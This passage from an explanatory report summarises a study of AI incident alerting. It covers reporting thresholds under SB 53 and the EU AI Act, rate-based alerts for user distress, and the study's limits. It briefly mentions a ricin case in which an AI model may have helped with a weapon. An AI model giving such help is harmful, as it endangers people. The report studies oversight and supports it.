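They found similar gaps in the law. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act mostly require harm before a company has to report an incident. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's files counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. This sets the alert threshold after harm has occurred, which leaves no lead time. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under EU law but that future incidents may not be.

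Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. If any such case triggers an alert, the alert will never end. Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alert when the rate rises abnormally, as banks do with fraud. This would make the alert informative again, but someone would still have to decide whether the normal rate is acceptable.

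The study can't provide a hit rate or a false alarm ratio because ten incidents are too few, and the team that wrote the criteria also judged the results without an independent list of correct answers. Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have decided some cases differently.

In the ricin case, confirming one fact, that an AI model helped with the weapon, could have changed the response from none to immediate escalation. The developer may be the only one with records that could settle whether a model helped, and Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also have the least incentive to report what they find. They see this as an argument for mandatory reporting, because outsiders who could judge the harm often can't see the event that led to it.
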